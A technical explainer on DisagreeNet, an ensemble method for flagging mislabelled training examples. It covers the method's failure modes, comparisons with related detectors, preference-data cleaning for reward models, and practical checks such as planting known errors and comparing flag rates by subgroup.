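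A search turned up no test that compares a full ensemble with one-network scores at equal compute. The closest tests change other things too. The survey *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* also covers ensembles of independent models, but most of these either train the models on different subsets of the data, through cross-validation or random resampling, or combine different types of model. DisagreeNet's networks all have the same design and train on the whole training set, so results for those ensembles don't transfer directly to it.

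*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tests single-model and ensemble detectors after adjusting each model's probabilities using held-out data. The detectors include the area under the margin from successive states of one network, the small-loss score of a single model, and two methods that average the confidence of several models trained on subsets of the data. They differ in the score they use as well as in the number of models, so a difference in their results wouldn't show how much the ensemble itself helps.

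Newer work combines different detectors instead of copies of one network. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, run eight detectors on each dataset, including nearest-neighbour checks, outlier detectors and confident learning. A small network uses 19 properties of the dataset, such as the number of classes and how unbalanced they are, to predict how much weight each detector should get. On average the combination did about as well as confident learning alone, with gains on some datasets and losses on others. That is a small benefit for running eight detectors, but the results are for tabular data and have little bearing on whether averaging ten image classifiers is worthwhile.

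Anyone already training an ensemble can test, with little extra computation, how much the additional networks improve the ranking. They can add artificial label noise to a clean dataset, save each network's raw scores at every epoch, and calculate ELP and the mean-probability margin from the first network alone and then from all ten. They can then flag the same number of examples each time and compare the shares of mislabelled examples missed.

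## When the method fails and how to notice

DisagreeNet depends on four conditions. Networks must learn clean examples early and at about the same time, and memorise wrong labels late and separately. The true label must be the most common one on each kind of picture, and training must be slow enough for the difference in timing to show in the epoch-by-epoch record. Artificial noise on small photographs mostly meets these conditions, but real datasets can break any of them, sometimes without visibly changing the scores.

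### Clean examples that networks learn late

Networks can disagree about a picture even when no label is involved. Hacohen and colleagues gave their 27 ImageNet networks several sets of new pictures and measured the largest share of networks that gave the same answer. The networks agreed most on ImageNet's own test photographs. They agreed less on indoor scenes from another collection, computer-generated images and random pixels, and agreement fell as the pictures resembled the training photographs less. Networks probably also disagree more about rare kinds of pictures in the training set during the early epochs, so these pictures can get a low ELP even when their labels are right.

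Ambiguous pictures cause the same problem. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied it with photographs of skin. An early melanoma, a skin cancer, can look like a nevus, an ordinary mole, and even dermatologists may disagree until a laboratory has examined the tissue. The researchers added wrong labels to ISIC 2018, a set of about 10,000 skin photographs in seven categories, and tracked the entropy of a network's predictions, which is high when the network is uncertain. Entropy fell steadily on clean photographs and stayed high on mislabelled ones. However, a nevus labelled "melanoma" and a difficult nevus correctly labelled "nevus" had almost identical entropy curves.

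The team therefore counted the entropy as positive in epochs when the network predicts the given label and as negative in the others. The sum over all epochs is the signed entropy integral (SEI), and a low value suggests a wrong label. The table shows how SEI works for four nevi, assuming two classes, 100 epochs and constant confidence.

| Given label | The network's predictions | Plain entropy, summed | SEI | ELP, one network |
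|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | "Melanoma" for 30 epochs, then "nevus" for 70, at 60% confidence | 67.3 | +26.9 | 0.7 |
| Melanoma | "Nevus" throughout, at 60% confidence | 67.3 | −67.3 | 0 |
| Nevus | "Nevus" throughout, at 99% confidence | 5.6 | +5.6 | 1 |
| Melanoma | "Nevus" throughout, at 99% confidence | 5.6 | −5.6 | 0 |

Plain entropy can't separate the first two photographs, but SEI and ELP can, because the sign in SEI records the same match or mismatch that ELP counts. SEI also weights by entropy, so it is close to zero for the last photograph, the clearest error in the table, where the network confidently predicted a different class. Real networks are uncertain at the start of training, which reduces this effect, but it is still a reason to prefer a plain count of matches for obvious errors.

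On the skin photographs with 20% wrong labels, adding the sign raised the F1 from 0.45 to 0.59. The area under the margin reached 0.57, and flagging everything would give 0.33. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.59 means that the method misses about four in ten wrong labels and that about four in ten of its flags are false. Difficult clean images are still a large problem for the better methods. The test was also easier than real life in one respect. The team chose wrong labels by how often a trained classifier confused two classes, so a nevus that looked like a melanoma was no more likely to be mislabelled than a typical one, whereas dermatologists would make most of their mistakes on the misleading images.

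Li and colleagues also checked whether the method treats small classes unfairly, using patches of prostate tissue with half the labels wrong. The method wrongly flagged 14% of the clean patches in the smallest class and 22% to 26% in the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the smallest class made up 17% of the patches, so it wasn't really rare. The figures also can't show what happens to a rare subgroup within a class.

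The usual sign of this failure is a group of flagged pictures that look alike and have correct labels. One remedy is to track how a label's probability changes as well as how high it is. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) relies on the observation that the probability of the true label tends to grow faster than that of other classes early in training. Suppose the network gives a difficult cat 10%, 18% and 27% for "cat" in three successive epochs, and 60%, 56% and 50% for "dog". ELP records three mismatches, but the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 23, which suggests that "cat" is right. The trend is informative only early on, because a wrong label also gains probability once the network starts to memorise it.

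Another approach looks at what the network has already memorised. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measures how much leaving out one example changes a quantity calculated from the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, memorised wrong labels had a clearly positive effect, while the clean examples with the largest losses had an effect close to zero. These two groups can't be separated by loss. However, symmetric noise is the easiest kind, and it's unclear whether the result holds for errors that follow a pattern.

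### Wrong labels that every network learns

*The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* found near-binomial agreement on mislabelled examples when the label noise was artificial. If people make errors on a recognisable kind of picture, every network can learn those errors as a pattern.

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 trucks, 500 of them photographed from behind, and one worker always labels such pictures "automobile". If the worker labelled 100 of the 500, four in five rear views have the right label, so the networks learn to call them trucks and the 100 errors get low scores. If the worker labelled 350 of them, the networks learn that a truck seen from behind is an automobile. The 350 wrong labels then get high scores and the 150 right ones get low scores. DisagreeNet flags those 150, and removing them leaves only wrong labels on rear views. Replacing the flagged labels with the networks' prediction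 would be worse, since it would turn the 150 right labels into wrong ones.

Only 7% of truck labels are wrong in this example, so the problem isn't visible in the class's error rate. Training more networks doesn't help, because they all learn from the same labels. The scores may even form two clear peaks. The first sign is usually that a random sample of labels has a higher error rate than the method estimates, as would have happened on Clothing1M. Another is that reviewers find many correct labels of one type among the flagged examples.

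If the dataset records who labelled each picture, one can divide the workers into, say, five groups and score each group's labels with networks trained on the other four. In the truck example, the other workers' 150 rear views all have the label "truck", so these networks would expose the 350 errors. Ordinary cross-validation would not expose them because it spreads each worker's labels over all the parts. Splitting by worker fails if the workers make the same mistake, which is likely when the picture is misleading.

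A model trained on other data can be used to check the labels, because the dataset's errors can't have influenced it. SimiFeat uses a pre-trained model to find similar pictures and compares their labels. DeFT and LEMoN both use CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Li and colleagues compared these methods on photographs with human labelling errors (CIFAR-100N) and on the skin photographs with 20% artificial errors. The table gives the F1 scores.

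| Method | CIFAR-100N | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| LEMoN | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| DeFT | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Area under the margin | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| SEI | 0.81 | 0.59 |

On everyday photographs, the outside models did as well as or better than the area under the margin. On skin lesions they did much worse, probably because their earlier training had taught them little about skin. An outside model is therefore a poor check on specialised images, where human errors are also hardest to spot.

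### Classes in which most labels are wrong

Most detectors in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues did no better than chance on the Clothing1M class with 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Two faults can produce numbers like these, and they affect ELP differently.

In the first case, the label itself is unreliable. Suppose 149 deer and 1,185 horses have the label "deer", while thousands of other horses have the label "horse". The networks classify the horses as "horse", so the 1,185 wrong labels get low scores. But the 149 deer are a rare subgroup, which the networks may learn late. If they do, the deer also score low, and the ranking within the "deer" class is close to random.

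In the second case, most examples of a class have the wrong label. Of 1,334 deer, 149 are labelled "deer" and 1,185 are labelled "horse". The networks learn to label deer as horses, so the 149 correct labels look like the errors and a detector would do worse than chance.

High noise spread over all classes leads to the same problem. Li and colleagues tested SEI on the prostate patches, which have four classes, with up to 80% wrong labels, and concluded that it stayed stable at an F1 of about 0.8. Flagging everything gives a useful comparison:

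| Wrong labels (symmetric) | Share with the right label | Share with each wrong label | F1 of SEI | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 30% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 20% | 27% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

At 70% noise the method is no better than flagging everything, and at 80% it is clearly worse. With four classes and 80% noise, the right label is the least common one in every class, so a network has no majority to learn from. F1 stays stable and so doesn't reveal this failure, as the last column shows.

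A class like this is easy to find by hand. In a random sample of 20 labels from the Clothing1M class, about 18 would be wrong. If only half of the class's labels were wrong, the chance of finding 18 or more errors in 20 would be about 1 in 5,000. Sampling 20 labels from each of Clothing1M's 14 classes takes 280 checks. A random sample of 280 from the whole dataset would contain too few pictures from a small class to reveal the problem.

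The best remedy is to ignore the detector and send the whole class to reviewers. For the Clothing1M class, that means 1,334 checks, of which only 149 are unnecessary. If nobody can check them, one can drop the labels of that class or merge it with the class that people confuse it with, though this loses the distinction between the two.

### Models that learn within a few epochs

Many people now fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on their own data. Such a model may fit nearly all the given labels, right and wrong, within two or three epochs. With ten networks and three epochs, ELP can take only 31 values. The period when wrong labels stand out may also end before the first epoch does.

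Fine-tuned copies are also less independent. They start from the same weights and differ only in the new output layer and the order of the batches. If the scores of two copies have a correlation r, the standard deviation of the average of N scores is

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

where σ is the standard deviation of one score. With σ = 0.15 and ten independent networks, this is 0.047. With r = 0.5 it is 0.111, and it never falls below 0.106 however many copies one trains. Whatever the pre-trained model gets wrong about a picture, all the copies tend to get wrong.

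A user can recognise this failure from the training accuracy. If the networks predict almost all the given labels after the first or second epoch, the average over later epochs contains little information. In Li and colleagues' test on the prostate patches with 50% noise, SEI from the first 50 of 150 epochs reached an F1 of 0.75. Later windows of 50 epochs reached only 0.50 to 0.57, which is worse than flagging everything. The full run did best, at 0.82, so the later epochs were useful only when combined with the early ones.

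One way to score examples during a short run is to use only the first epoch. If the program records each prediction just before the network trains on that example, the network can't yet have memorised its label. The earliest predictions are poor because the output layer is still untrained, so one can discard those from the first half of the epoch. With ten networks, each shuffling the data separately, an example has a 1/1,024 chance of falling in the discarded half for all ten, so about 49 of 50,000 examples would get no score. Using the first epoch keeps memorisation from affecting the scores but doesn't protect against errors that follow a pattern, which a network can learn from other examples within the same epoch.

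Another option is to keep the pre-trained model fixed and train small networks on its outputs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) does this for a different purpose, with a three-layer network and a fixed language model. Ten small networks would take little compute to train, and every layer in each would have its own starting weights. But they would all still lack any information missing from the fixed model's outputs.

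Checked labels can also help in choosing which epochs to count, if there are enough of them. Pickler and colleagues tried this on tabular data, where some networks had memorised many wrong labels by the end of training. On the human-activity data, the last-epoch loss missed 33% of the wrong labels, while the loss at an earlier epoch, chosen using about 74 checked rows, missed 10%. On the mushroom data, the mean loss missed only 0.2%, and using 59 checked rows to choose the epochs raised this to 12%. Only about 12 of those rows had wrong labels, which is too few to tell good choices from lucky ones. With about 300 checked rows, the missed share fell back to 0.3%.

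### Text and human preferences

Most of the evidence for DisagreeNet comes from images and from networks trained from scratch. The text experiment by Hacohen and colleagues used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models, and Pickler and colleagues leave text and transformers to future work. Li and colleagues tested a transformer on the skin photographs with 20% noise, where it reached an F1 of 0.57, against 0.58 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The record of matches over epochs therefore seems informative for transformers too, at least when using one network on images.

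*DynClean* (2025) applies a similar record to text. The task is to find names of people, places and other things in sentences, with labels that a program produces by matching words against an existing list. The method follows one model through training instead of comparing several copies. It averages the model's margin or its probability for the given label, and sets the cut-off with planted examples from a class that doesn't exist. Such automatic labels are likely to contain shared errors, because a name missing from the list gets the label "not a name" every time it appears, and all copies of a network would learn that regular mistake.

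Human preference data raises further difficulties. To train a chatbot, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and the developers then train the chatbot to get high scores. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning such data, and two of them resemble DisagreeNet:

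- **Voting.** Six publicly available reward models score both answers. Each votes against the label if it gives the rejected answer the higher score, and the method flags a pair if more than half of them do, or in a stricter version if all of them do.
- **Reward gap.** Eight reward models, trained on the noisy data itself from different random seeds, score both answers. The method flags the pairs where the preferred answer has the smallest average lead.

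The second method is closer to ELP, since its models differ only in their random seeds. ELP records how agreement among several models develops over the epochs. As Yeh and Li describe them, neither of these two methods does this, although both compare several models. DynClean does follow training over time, but for only one model.

The table gives the average reward of a chatbot trained on each cleaned dataset, as scored by another reward model. Higher is better.

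| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, remove | Unanimous vote, remove | Majority vote, flip the label | Reward gap, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 6.28 | 7.01 | 6.33 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.05 | 4.03 | 3.89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.27 | 3.18 | 6.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.21 | 5.46 | 6.53 |

Removing pairs that most of the outside models voted against gave the best result on every dataset. Filtering with the eight models trained on the noisy data helped less, and on UltraFeedback it made the result worse. This fits the idea that models trained on the same labels share their errors, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The comparison may also favour voting, because reward models chose the data and another reward model judged the outcome. When GPT-4o was the judge, a method that keeps the more complex prompts beat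 majority voting on two of the four datasets.

Yeh and Li also read 50 pairs that majority voting had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and some had correct labels. When both answers were harmful, the models' votes tended to split. Disagreement on preference data can mean that neither answer is better, in which case flipping the label doesn't help. Because nobody knows the true preference, Yeh and Li can't report precision or recall.

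*CleanRM* (2026), another paper on reward models, points to the same difficulty. It argues that the chance of a wrong preference label varies from pair to pair, and uses a small set of checked preferences to correct for this. ELP scores should also span a narrower range on preference data. With only two possible labels, an untrained network matches the given one about half the time, so a mislabelled pair starts training with an agreement near 0.5, rather than near 0.1 as with ten classes.

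### Checks to run on a new dataset

#### Plant known errors

You can estimate DisagreeNet's recall by changing the labels of about 1% of the examples before training, keeping a list of them, and measuring the share of them that it flags. With 500 changed labels and a recall of 90%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points.

The way label errors are planted to test the method matters more than their number. Random labels give an optimistic result because they resemble symmetric noise. Ali and colleagues use a harder test on tabular data. They fit a simple classifier, take the examples whose given label gets the lowest probability, and replace each label with a random other one. This puts the errors on difficult examples, but the new labels are still implausible. If the dataset already has errors, the lowest-ranked examples also include some of those, and a random replacement may accidentally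 correct them. A better test gives moderately difficult examples the class that a trained network ranks second. If the method finds 97% of the random errors and 60% of the plausible ones, the 60% is the better guide to how well it finds human mistakes.

Planted errors can't measure precision, and they don't show whether the dataset has shared errors of its own.

#### Inspect a random sample of flags and of everything else

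Reviewers should see the two samples mixed together, without the given label or the networks' prediction, so that neither influences them. Suppose the method flags 10,000 of 50,000 examples. If 150 of 200 sampled flagged examples are mislabelled, precision is about 75%, so the method found about 7,500 errors. If 20 of 400 sampled unflagged examples are mislabelled, about 2,000 errors remain among the other 40,000. Recall is then 7,500/9,500, or 79%. The sample of unflagged examples is small, so the true recall could easily be between 72% and 87%.

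People often skip checking a sample of the unflagged examples because most of their labels are right. But errors that all the networks have learned go unflagged, so checking only the flagged examples would miss them.

#### Compare flag rates by class and subgroup

Calculate the share of flagged examples for each class and for any subgroup the data records, such as the camera, the hospital, the worker or the source website. Suppose the method flags 20% of the dataset but 27 of the 60 pictures from one camera. One would expect 12 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The flag rate alone doesn't reveal whether those pictures have bad labels or are simply unusual, but a few dozen checks in that group usually will:

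| Labels of flagged examples | Labels of unflagged examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Real errors, which the method finds |
| Mostly right | Mostly right | A rare or difficult subgroup |
| Mostly right | Many wrong | An error that all the networks have learned |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | A group with mostly wrong labels |

The remedy for the second row is to exempt the subgroup from automatic removal. For the last two rows, it is to have people check the whole group instead of using the scores.

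#### Repeat with another architecture

Examples that only one architecture flags are more likely to be clean pictures that are difficult for that architecture. To measure the effect of changing the architecture, one needs to know how much the flags change when it stays the same. One can split ten DenseNets into two groups of five and compare their flags, then train five ResNets and compare their flags with those of either DenseNet group. If the two DenseNet groups share 9,200 of 10,000 flags and a DenseNet group shares 8,000 with the ResNets, the change of architecture accounts for about 1,200 of the differences, and reviewers can start with those.

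Agreement between the architectures is weaker evidence. Different designs learn examples in a similar order, so both will usually learn to classify a truck seen from behind as an automobile if most such trucks are labelled that way.
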